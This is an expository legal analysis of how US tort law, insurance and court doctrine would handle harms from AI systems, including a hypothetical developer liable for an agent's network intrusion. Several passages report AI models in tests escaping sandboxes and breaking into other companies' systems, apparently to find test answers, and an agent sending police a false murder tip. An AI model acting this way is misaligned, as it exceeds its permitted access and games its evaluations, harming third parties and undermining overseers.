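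Early car cases were often about horses. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a carefully driven steam carriage had frightened the plaintiffs' horse. The New York court thought a machine "puffing and snorting through the streets" might be a nuisance but decided this one was not. The decision was reasonable, but within a few decades most roads had too few horses for the question to matter.

Aviation shows how long an early rule can last. In 1938 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the common law, classified flying as an ultrahazardous activity. Under that classification, whoever flew a plane that crashed had to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody had been careless. The classification suited the planes of the 1920s better than later airliners, but the institute kept this strict liability in its next summary in the 1970s, when many courts were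 already using ordinary negligence.

Judges applied defamation law to radio by comparing the form of a broadcast to writing and speech. The law treated written defamation (libel) more severely than spoken defamation (slander), partly because writing lasts. In *Hartmann v. Winchell* (1947), New York's highest court held that a broadcaster who read defamatory remarks from a script had committed libel. His listeners could not see the script, and the remarks would have hurt the plaintiff just as much if he had ad-libbed them. Judge Stanley Fuld agreed with the result but thought the court should have based it on the harm that broadcasting can do.

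*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes a more general version of this objection, which Posner and the philosophers Larry Alexander and Ronald Dworkin have made. A green hat resembles a green truck in color, but that is no reason to treat them alike. Fuld meets the objection by starting from the reason for punishing libel more severely and then asking whether that reason applies to radio.

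Early victims of a new product have trouble winning in court, as a case about Tasers shows. In a suit over the death of a man named Rosa, the Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer did not have to warn that its stun gun might cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because nobody could have known of that risk when the company made the gun. In most states, someone injured by a new product in an unforeseen way will lose a failure-to-warn claim, but a later victim of the same danger may win because the first injury made it known. An AI developer would have more trouble using this defense if its own staff had written reports about the danger.

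In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a psychological reason to distrust rules made in individual cases. Judges who make a rule for thousands of future disputes see only one of them in detail. Because that dispute is vivid and involves real people, they are likely to think it more typical than it is. This is a good answer to the common belief that judges make better rules because they work with real facts. But legislators can make the same mistake. New York's 1903 privacy statute fitted Abigail Roberson's case so closely that it did not cover voices.

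Abraham and his fellow historian White answer part of this criticism. In a passage Sharkey quotes, they write that pressure for change "is almost always filtered through received doctrinal frameworks". A judge who uses an old category draws on the experience of everyone who applied it before, which should reduce the influence of one memorable plaintiff. For example, when courts began to let people sue for deliberately inflicted emotional distress, the scholar William Prosser's treatise discussed the new tort alongside assault and battery. Judges could then treat it as similar to torts they already knew how to handle.

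Sharkey accepts most of this but thinks Abraham and White underestimate how often the US Supreme Court breaks the continuity. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court required public officials suing the press for libel to prove actual malice, a requirement that later helped defeat Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. Sharkey argues that the Court could have protected the newspaper on narrower grounds and left state courts to develop the old law of libel. Continuity also does not guarantee good rules. The reasoning in *Hartmann* was flawed because the court preserved the distinction between libel and slander.

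### Two judges on whether an app is a product

Judge Kuhl's ruling that social media platforms were not products appears to conflict with Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI was one for Garcia's claims about its design. Abraham and White could reasonably argue that the difference is mostly in the labels, since proving a defective design is often much like proving negligence. Both judges used familiar categories and tried to separate an app's features from the ideas it conveys, and K.G.M. won before Kuhl even though Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were not products.

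Both judges distinguish features from ideas, and Graham's and Schauer's concerns apply to that distinction. The judges were dealing with harm to children, for whom age checks and parental controls are obvious safeguards. Those features would do nothing for an adult whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged. A chatbot may also look like a social media app on a phone, but the company's own software writes the chatbot's words. Judges who applied the same distinction to both would be relying on a similarity of form, much as the court did with Winchell's script.

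The critics have the better argument on this point, but judges could still fix the problem in the way Gennaioli and Shleifer describe. A later court could accept the distinction for platforms but hold that it matters less when the company's software composed the words. That would add a relevant fact to the rule, as the second judge did by asking where the dog was.

However, their model describes appeal judges, who set binding precedents, and Kuhl and Conway are trial judges. Niblett and colleagues excluded trial rulings from their count for the same reason. Meta and YouTube's appeal against the K.G.M. verdict could produce the first binding decision on whether jurors can separate an app's features from its content, but it would concern infinite scroll and autoplay rather than chatbots.

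## Which harms do existing doctrines leave uncompensated?

Even if judges agreed on every rule about AI, many injured people could still receive nothing. Courts award no damages for some kinds of harm. Other victims have a claim that is valid in law but cannot prove it or find anyone to sue. And some disasters would cost so much that the company responsible could pay only a fraction of the damages.

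### Harms that earn no damages

The tort that protected Bette Midler covers only widely known voices, so a little-known actor whose voice a company clones cannot recover under it. Unless her state has a statute like New York's or Tennessee's, her only claim may be under her contract, if she has one.

Judges have long distrusted claims for distress without physical injury, because they are easy to invent and could come from anyone who hears about an accident. Judge Cote dismissed the DraftKings gamblers' suit for lack of physical injury, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide for AI companies, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), treats her ruling as a limit on similar claims over chatbots. The rule could matter to three of the eight cases described in the request to combine the San Francisco suits against OpenAI, because those three involve no death. But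 California has been more generous than New York. In 1968 its Supreme Court let a mother sue over the shock of seeing a car kill her young daughter, although the car had never endangered the mother. In 1989 it limited such claims to close relatives who were present and understood what was happening.

The economic loss rule leaves most purely financial losses to the parties' contract, and AI contracts tend to favor the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the bakery's AI supplier used the same terms and charged $50 a month, the bakery could recover at most $600 for five years of overpriced flour.

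A court would recognize a five-dollar loss, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover it, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer even if it wins. Jake Moffatt won his small claim against Air Canada in a tribunal he could use without a lawyer. If a shopping agent overcharged ten million people by five dollars each, the seller would keep $50 million unless a court let the shoppers sue as a group. They would have to show that their claims raised the same questions. Workday disputes that this is true of the job applicants suing it.

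Negligence law gives no damages for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to CSIS. The owner of any computers damaged by a run could sue, but nobody has a negligence claim over a run that did no damage, however careless the test was.

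Federal courts require a concrete harm even when Congress has created a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared only first and last names with a government list and flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages for the false alerts, because the bureau had not sent their reports to any business during the period in question. A judge can order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone, but the plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to cause her serious harm soon.

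### Harms that are hard to prove or pursue

A chatbot is rarely the only influence on a person in crisis. Arnold & Porter expects defendants to point to earlier mental illness, other pressures in the user's life and the user's efforts to get around safeguards. A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong, so people whom the defendant did injure can go uncompensated.

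Suppose ten in every million users would have a psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and a badly designed chatbot raises the number to fifteen. The chatbot has caused five episodes, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's episode is only one in three. If the patients have only statistics as evidence, all fifteen lose. If the chatbot had raised the number to twenty-one, all twenty-one might win, including the ten who would have fallen ill anyway. Chatbot users have one advantage over the smokers who sued tobacco companies, because they often have a transcript that lets a jury read what the software wrote in the hours before someone came to harm.

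Other evidence stays with the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions, but it had no contract with OpenAI that entitled it to one, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. Hugging Face could demand the log in discovery if it sued, but a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, and Hugging Face might need some of the facts in the log to do that.

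Some defendants cannot be found, sued or made to pay. The account behind the clone of Kenjiro Tsuda's voice had disappeared before the Tokyo court ruled. The security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in July 2026 in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did everything else. The victims may never learn that person's name, and if they do, he may live in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. Suing a foreign government is harder still, because American courts can hear such cases only under limited exceptions. Victims of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 face this problem, because Anthropic said a Chinese state group had used AI to run it.

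When a developer lets anyone download its model, the developer cannot monitor how people use the copies, block an abuser or take the copies back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Product liability law often excuses a manufacturer if somebody else substantially changed the product and the change caused the injury. A plaintiff can reply that the developer should have expected the change, since people routinely strip safeguards from such models, but she would be asking a court to extend the law. If that argument fails, she can sue only the person who misused the model, who may be hard to find.

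Customers often give up their right to sue when they accept a company's terms, which may send every dispute to a private arbitrator and forbid group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause that made them arbitrate alone, although California law would have let them join a class action. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration and relied on terms her son accepted at fifteen to cap its liability at $100. The company disputed her account. These clauses generally do not bind people who never accepted the terms, so they do not stop Robby Starbuck or the widow of a man killed at Florida State from suing.

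Neither arbitration decisions nor settlements set precedent. The Garcia family's settlement with Character Technologies may have compensated them, but it left the next family with only one trial judge's preliminary order to cite.

### What if the loss is bigger than the company?

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Regulators set rules before anyone is hurt, while tort law makes injurers pay afterwards. He argued that the choice between them depends on four factors:

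- whether officials or private parties know more about the risk
- whether injurers could pay in full for the harm they do
- whether they would face a lawsuit at all
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well if companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because the companies can then choose the cheapest precaution themselves. It also costs little to run when accidents are rare, since courts act only when somebody sues, while inspectors have to check everyone. It works badly if injurers cannot pay or expect to escape suit. Shavell concluded that tort law should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well.

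Developers of advanced AI know their models better than any agency does, which favors liability over regulation. But many people with good claims will never sue, and the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns, which both favor regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers give less weight to damages they may never have to pay.

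A developer's limited ability to pay can greatly reduce its expected liability. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer can pay only $10 billion, its expected liability is just $1 million. A safeguard that cost $20 million and eliminated the danger would spare the public $100 million in expected harm but save the developer only $1 million in expected damages. If the disaster happened, the victims would collect one cent for each dollar they had lost.

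Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose no more than it owns. He also shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose an AI developer with limited assets faces $1 million in expected damages, and an $800,000 safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $500,000, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, the developer would buy it if courts regarded it as reasonable care, because doing so would remove the full $1 million in expected damages. A safeguard costing more than $1 million would still not be worth buying.

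Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their reputations and consciences, but the threat of damages adds little incentive at this scale.

An insurer could pay what the developer cannot, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, and seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. For the AI developer, the share would be 99 percent. Shavell (2005) therefore examined laws that require people to hold enough assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. But insurance can weaken customers' reason to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful they are and so cannot charge careless ones more.

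### How insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI losses. Most business liability policies used to make no mention of AI, so they covered those losses by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) calls this "silent AI". In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published six forms for excluding generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which normally includes libel. The general liability exclusions took effect in January 2026.

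Insurers had filed AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records cover exclusions that insurers may use, and nobody seems to know how many policies contain one. AIG has obtained the option but says it has no plans to use it. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms could not say how many insurers had adopted them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

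Figures on how regulators responded also conflict, though both indicate that regulators resisted little. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats a report that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41 percent, with fewer than 1 percent refused, but many of the remaining requests may still have been pending.

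Under the broadest ISO exclusion, a builder who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later injury connected to that estimate. W.R. Berkley, another insurer, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a plaintiff who blamed AI in her complaint could lose access to the insurance money. Henson observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that plaintiffs tend to sue insured defendants and to word their claims to fit the policy. Some will presumably learn to leave AI out, which would give judges fewer cases in which to develop the law. Henson also finds that standard policies do not usually cover mental and emotional harm, so many chatbot claims would be uninsured even without the new exclusions.

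Insurers can pay for a warehouse fire because other warehouses don't burn down on the same day, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model and suffer losses from it at once. According to The Decoder, an executive at the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire production run of defective goods before anyone notices.

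Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, typically up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. ISO was drafting further exclusions for AI agents in July 2026, according to CSIS.

An insurance exclusion does not change who is liable, but it can leave a defendant unable to pay awards that insurance would have covered. A large developer could pay a $2 million injury award without insurance, but a small builder probably couldn't, and the injured person would bear most of the loss despite having a valid claim.

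### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

Courts have closed gaps before. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumor because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took. The trial judge dismissed the suit because a plaintiff normally has to show which defendant hurt her.

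The majority started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had fired carelessly toward a companion and one of them hit him in the eye. The court had made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. That approach would have been unfair to the drug companies, because only five of the 200 were before the court and perhaps none of them had made the pills. The majority therefore based each company's liability on its market share. Sindell said that six or seven companies had made 90 percent of the DES sold. If she sued the makers of a "substantial" share, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made her mother's pills. A company with 30 percent of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million judgment.

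Three of the seven judges dissented. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had played no part in the injury, and that nobody knew what "substantial" meant. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. That answer is persuasive for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous.

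AI models are not interchangeable in that way. Suppose a scammer clones a woman's voice to trick her father out of his savings, and nobody can tell which of several cloning tools he used. If the court divided the loss by market share, a company that checked whether speakers had consented would pay at the same rate as one that did not. The court also could not use sales to calculate a share for free tools. Market shares would not help the fifteen patients with psychosis either, because they know which chatbot they used but not whether it made them ill.

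*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), an older case that the *Sindell* majority discussed, may be more useful. A patient was injured while unconscious during surgery and could not say who had done it, so the California Supreme Court made the doctors and a nurse explain what had happened. The drug companies in *Sindell* argued that they knew no more than the plaintiff did about whose pills her mother had taken. The majority accepted this but still shifted the burden of proof to them. A developer that keeps a log of everything its agent did knows far more than the person the agent harmed, so a judge would have a stronger reason to make the developer explain what happened.

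Courts can therefore do a good deal to help plaintiffs who lack proof, and they can drop limits that judges invented, such as the fame requirement. They can do less when defendants can't pay. The *Sindell* majority justified its rule partly on the ground that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, but many companies may soon be unable to buy such insurance for AI.

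## What would interim liability for advanced AI harms look like?

In the second half of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had entered other companies' computer systems without permission. None of the affected companies appears to have sued yet. If one does, and no new statute covers the case, a judge will have to rely on torts that courts developed in cases involving, for example, tugboats, junk email and dynamite.

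### Break-ins during tests

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions, and the company found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which the models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, and it called some of their behavior reckless. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

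OpenAI had more warning before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The company did not yet understand what this meant when it dealt with a related outage in early July, and it restarted the tests. It now calls the incident a "warning shot".

Companies cannot sue over intrusions they never hear about. In October, Anthropic disclosed that months earlier another of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered leading developers to reveal known incidents and help repair any damage, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026).

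States have reacted faster than the companies whose systems were entered. In August, fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's October lawsuit, which includes the claim about testing autonomous agents, alleges violations of the state's consumer fraud law. If the testing claim also relies on that law, a judge will have to decide whether the law covers tests that no customer took part in. Even if Iowa won, Hugging Face would not necessarily receive any compensation.

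### A $40 million repair bill and $300 million in lost sales

Suppose a California developer tests how well a new agent can hack, with the usual safeguards turned off. A contractor sets up the test and accidentally leaves an internet connection open. While looking for the answer to the test, the agent enters the network of a company that hosts online shops and corrupts so many files that the company spends $40 million rebuilding its systems. The shops are offline for four days and lose $300 million in sales. Nobody at the developer chose the target, but a month earlier an engineer had reported that another agent had reached the internet.

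No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the results below are inferences from older cases.

| Claim | Hosting company's $40 million | Shops' $300 million | How firm is the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Probably nothing | Nothing | Moderate for the host, firm for the shops |
| Negligence | Probably most of it | Nothing in most states | Fairly firm for both |
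| Product liability | Nothing | Nothing | Fairly firm |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Probably nothing | Nothing | Weak for the host, fairly firm for the shops |

### Can a developer trespass by accident?

Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's movable property. Courts adapted it to computers in the 1990s. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), Cyber Promotions kept sending bulk advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers after CompuServe told it to stop. A federal judge in Ohio treated the electronic signals as physical contact with CompuServe's machines. He ordered Cyber Promotions to stop because its messages used up disk space and processing power.

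The California Supreme Court limited this idea in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had sent six messages criticizing Intel to as many as 35,000 of its workers. The court ruled for him by four votes to three because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down, and Intel's objection was to what its employees had read.

The hosting company could easily meet the *Hamidi* test, since its systems needed $40 million of repairs, but it would have difficulty proving intent. The tort does not require bad motives, and a man who takes a stranger's coat believing it is his own still intends to take that coat. But the developer did not intend its agent to touch the hosting company's computers at all. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered a company to stop using software that visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a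 day, but that company had deliberately sent the software there.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, liability depends heavily on whether a court compares the model to an employee or a tool. The model correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. A human tester who did that would have committed the tort, and the tester's employer would have been vicariously liable. If the model is only a tool, nobody formed the necessary intent. A judge could attribute the model's choice to the developer, but that would be a larger change in the law than treating an email as physical contact.

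The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, probably would not help either. It lets some victims sue, but it targets people who access computers intentionally and expressly bars suits over the negligent design of software.

The shops have no trespass claim because the damaged computers were not theirs.

### What would a careful developer have done?

Negligence does not require intent. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The hosting company would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet that duty, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

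The developer might respond that it ran the test as other laboratories do. Anthropic says it is standard to run such tests without the safeguards that come with released models, which is sensible when the purpose is to find out what a model can do. But common practice in an industry does not settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbor. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owners of these two because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

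*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between common and reasonable practice for AI laboratories, and calls for developers to document their safety measures. Checking whether a supposedly sealed test can reach the internet costs little compared with rebuilding a company's network, just as radios cost little compared with a cargo of coal. The engineer's warning strengthens the case against the developer. A jury would probably find the developer careless, and this is one of the firmer predictions here.

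The 2026 disclosures will matter even more for later accidents. The states suing OpenAI already argue that harm from rogue agents was foreseeable, while OpenAI says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Whatever a court decides about July, a developer whose agent escapes in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later repairs to prove it was careless before making them, but they can use earlier accidents to show that it knew of the danger.

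The developer could still reduce what it pays by blaming the contractor that left the connection open or the hosting company. Many states would divide the damages between the developer and the contractor. If the agent had entered through a flaw that the hosting company had known about for months, and a jury put 25 percent of the blame on that company, the $40 million in damages would fall to $30 million.

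A harder question is whether corrupted files count as damaged property. If they don't, the repair bill is a purely financial loss, which the economic loss rule might bar the company from recovering. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona held that a power failure that wiped programming from a company's computers had physically damaged them. Three years later a federal appeals court in Virginia held that software and data were not tangible property. The hosting company has a good argument because its servers stopped working, which is closer to physical damage than to a purely financial loss. It would have more trouble recovering the cost of investigating parts of its network that the agent entered but did not change.

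### What if nobody knows why the agent escaped?

Without the engineer's report, the hosting company might know only that the agent got out. Courts have long let juries infer carelessness from some accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the English court thought barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

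Ramakrishnan wants to extend this reasoning to what he calls behavioral malfunctions. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person, such as breaking into a stranger's network, a jury could find the developer careless without expert evidence about the model's engineering. The developer could still show that it had been careful. This would be a modest change, and judges will probably accept it in some states. An expert could object that people had much more experience with barrels than they have with AI agents, and that nobody yet knows how often a carefully run agent misbehaves.

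Ramakrishnan also identifies a "remedial black hole". If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, nobody may be liable under current law, because the agent cannot commit fraud and the developer usually has no duty to prevent financial loss. He would give developers a duty to take care that their agents do not do what intentional tort law and criminal law forbid people to do. This avoids the problem with vicarious liability, since the wrong would be the developer's own carelessness. Adopting this duty would be a larger step than adopting the malfunction rule, because courts have often refused to impose a duty in such cases.

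### Why the shops probably lose

Even a shop with a perfect claim would recover only its lost profits, not its full lost sales, because it still has the stock it didn't sell. If the shops normally kept 20 cents of each dollar as profit, their $300 million in lost sales would mean $60 million in lost profits.

Most courts would award nothing to businesses that lost only income because of an AI failure. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak from a gas storage site had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses sued for the customers they had lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. It saw no sensible place to draw the line, since suppliers and employees lose money too. New York's highest court took the same view in a 2001 case about a collapsed wall that had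 closed part of Madison Avenue. A California AI developer would cite the gas leak case in its first motion.

The shops would have a better chance of recovering their losses in New Jersey. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical leak at a freight yard forced an airline out of its terminal, and the state's supreme court let the airline sue for lost business. But the court required the defendant to have reason to foresee harm to a particular group. That could be hard for the shops to show, because the developer, unlike a railroad next to an airport, had no idea which network its agent would enter. Even Ramakrishnan's proposal might not help the shops, since the agent was looking for an answer, not trying to close them down.

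The shops' contracts with the hosting company may entitle them to a partial refund of their fees. If so, the hosting company can probably add those refunds to its own claim, because they follow from damage to its property. The shops would still bear almost all of their other losses.

This gap weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer could prevent such intrusions by spending $700,000 on a second, independent check of its test environment. Without the check, the chance of this accident is 1 in 100, and the expected loss to the hosting company and the shops together is $1 million, so the check is worth buying. But if the developer expects to pay only for repairs, its expected liability is $400,000, and it saves money by skipping the check. The gap may be smaller because some of the shops' customers would have bought from competitors instead.

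### A model nobody sold

Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products commercially, and the developer had not released this agent to anyone. Ramakrishnan considers this limit one of the doctrine's main weaknesses for advanced AI. Product liability would not cover accidents inside laboratories or harm from stolen models, even if every state agreed that software was a product. Courts could extend the doctrine, but they have little reason to when the hosting company can sue for negligence.

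Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a sale. Courts apply it to blasting with dynamite, where debris may hit someone however carefully the crew works. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing advanced AI to blasting and to keeping a tiger. Under the American Law Institute's most recent summary of the doctrine, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

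The second condition depends on how the judge describes the activity. More than a billion people use AI, but very few companies run hacking agents with the safeguards off, so the hosting company would argue for the narrower description.

The first condition is harder to meet. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that developers cannot fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure, and would make them pay without asking juries to decipher research papers. But Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data, so the shops would probably recover nothing under it.

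The hosting company also faces an unfavorable precedent in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A toxic chemical had leaked from a railroad car near Chicago, and a small railroad had to pay almost $1 million to clean it up. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with careless handling. Anthropic says its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Under Posner's reasoning, that admission weakens a claim for strict liability, though it supports one for negligence.

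A first plaintiff would therefore probably lose on this claim, though this prediction is weak because the doctrine gives judges much discretion. The argument would strengthen if developers improved their isolation and agents kept escaping anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

### If a criminal gives the order

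If a paying customer tells a released version of the agent to break into the hosting company's systems, the customer has committed trespass to chattels and probably a federal crime. The law is clearest in this case, but the customer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages.

The developer would argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, as OpenAI does in the Florida State case. Gun manufacturers won with that argument in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). New York's highest court held that they owed shooting victims no duty to market handguns more carefully, because they were too far removed from the criminals. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is much closer to the criminal, because it can see the customer's instructions and cut off the account, which a gun manufacturer cannot do after a sale.

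RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, found that developers face substantial liability if they neglect precautions, especially if they fall behind the industry's leading safety practices. It also found that developers could be liable when third parties misuse their systems, though this might vary by state.

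A judge would probably let the hosting company's claim against the developer proceed if the developer had ignored obvious warnings about the account. Winning would be harder, because the hosting company would have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, and the developer could reply that the criminal would have used another model. A product liability claim also becomes possible again in this variation, since the developer has now sold something, but it faces the same dispute over whether software is a product.

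### If anyone can download the model

A developer cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded, so a plaintiff would have to argue that publishing it was careless. That would require evidence of what the developer knew at the time, such as tests showing that the model could attack networks and that users could easily remove its safeguards. Product liability may not apply, because the developer did not sell the model.

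Courts have little experience with such cases, so any prediction is weak. They would probably hesitate to call a release careless when thousands of people use the same model for research or to defend their own systems. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits this situation better than strict liability because it lets courts consider benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose releasing a free model would bring the public $500 million in benefits and the developer $20 million, but criminals would be likely to do $100 million of damage with it. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would keep the model to itself, even though releasing it would do more good than harm. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable precautions could release the model without paying for the damage, but the victims would then bear the $100 million.

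Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would go further and exempt noncommercial, fully open-source systems, while accepting that this may increase misuse. Judges are unlikely to create such a broad exemption on their own. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive contains a similar exemption, but claimants can still sue under national negligence law.

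### If the lights go out

Finally, suppose the agent shuts down the electricity grid in several states during a cold week, killing 3,000 people and causing $200 billion in losses. The relatives of the dead would have stronger claims than the shops, because negligence law has always covered physical injury. They might also have the best case for strict liability. According to Kahn, Axios reported in October that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately planned for the backlash after a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack. If such plans exist, lawyers would use them to argue that the developer expected the danger.

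The relatives would still collect very little if the developer could pay only a small part of the damages. The developer would probably go into bankruptcy, which normally halts lawsuits and makes victims share what is left with other creditors. After its power lines started deadly wildfires, the California utility PG&E settled with victims in bankruptcy through a $13.5 billion fund, about half of which was PG&E shares. A developer's shares might be worth much less after it had caused a blackout. Kahn also reports that Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026.

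Under existing tort law, courts would recognize most claims for death and injury in a catastrophe, but defendants could not pay them. This prediction is firm because it depends more on arithmetic than on legal doctrine.

### A $10 billion award for a near miss

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would hold them strictly liable and make punitive damages much easier to win. After a smaller accident, a court would add damages that reflected the much larger disaster the developer had risked.

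To calculate the award, a court would divide the expected harm that no developer could pay for by the chance of a smaller accident that the developer could pay for and that leads to a successful lawsuit. Suppose a project creates $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, counting only losses too large to compensate or insure, and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing such a smaller accident. The award would be $10 billion. Before starting the project, the developer would expect to pay 1 percent of that, or $100 million, which equals the risk it imposes on everyone else, so in theory it would take every precaution worth taking.

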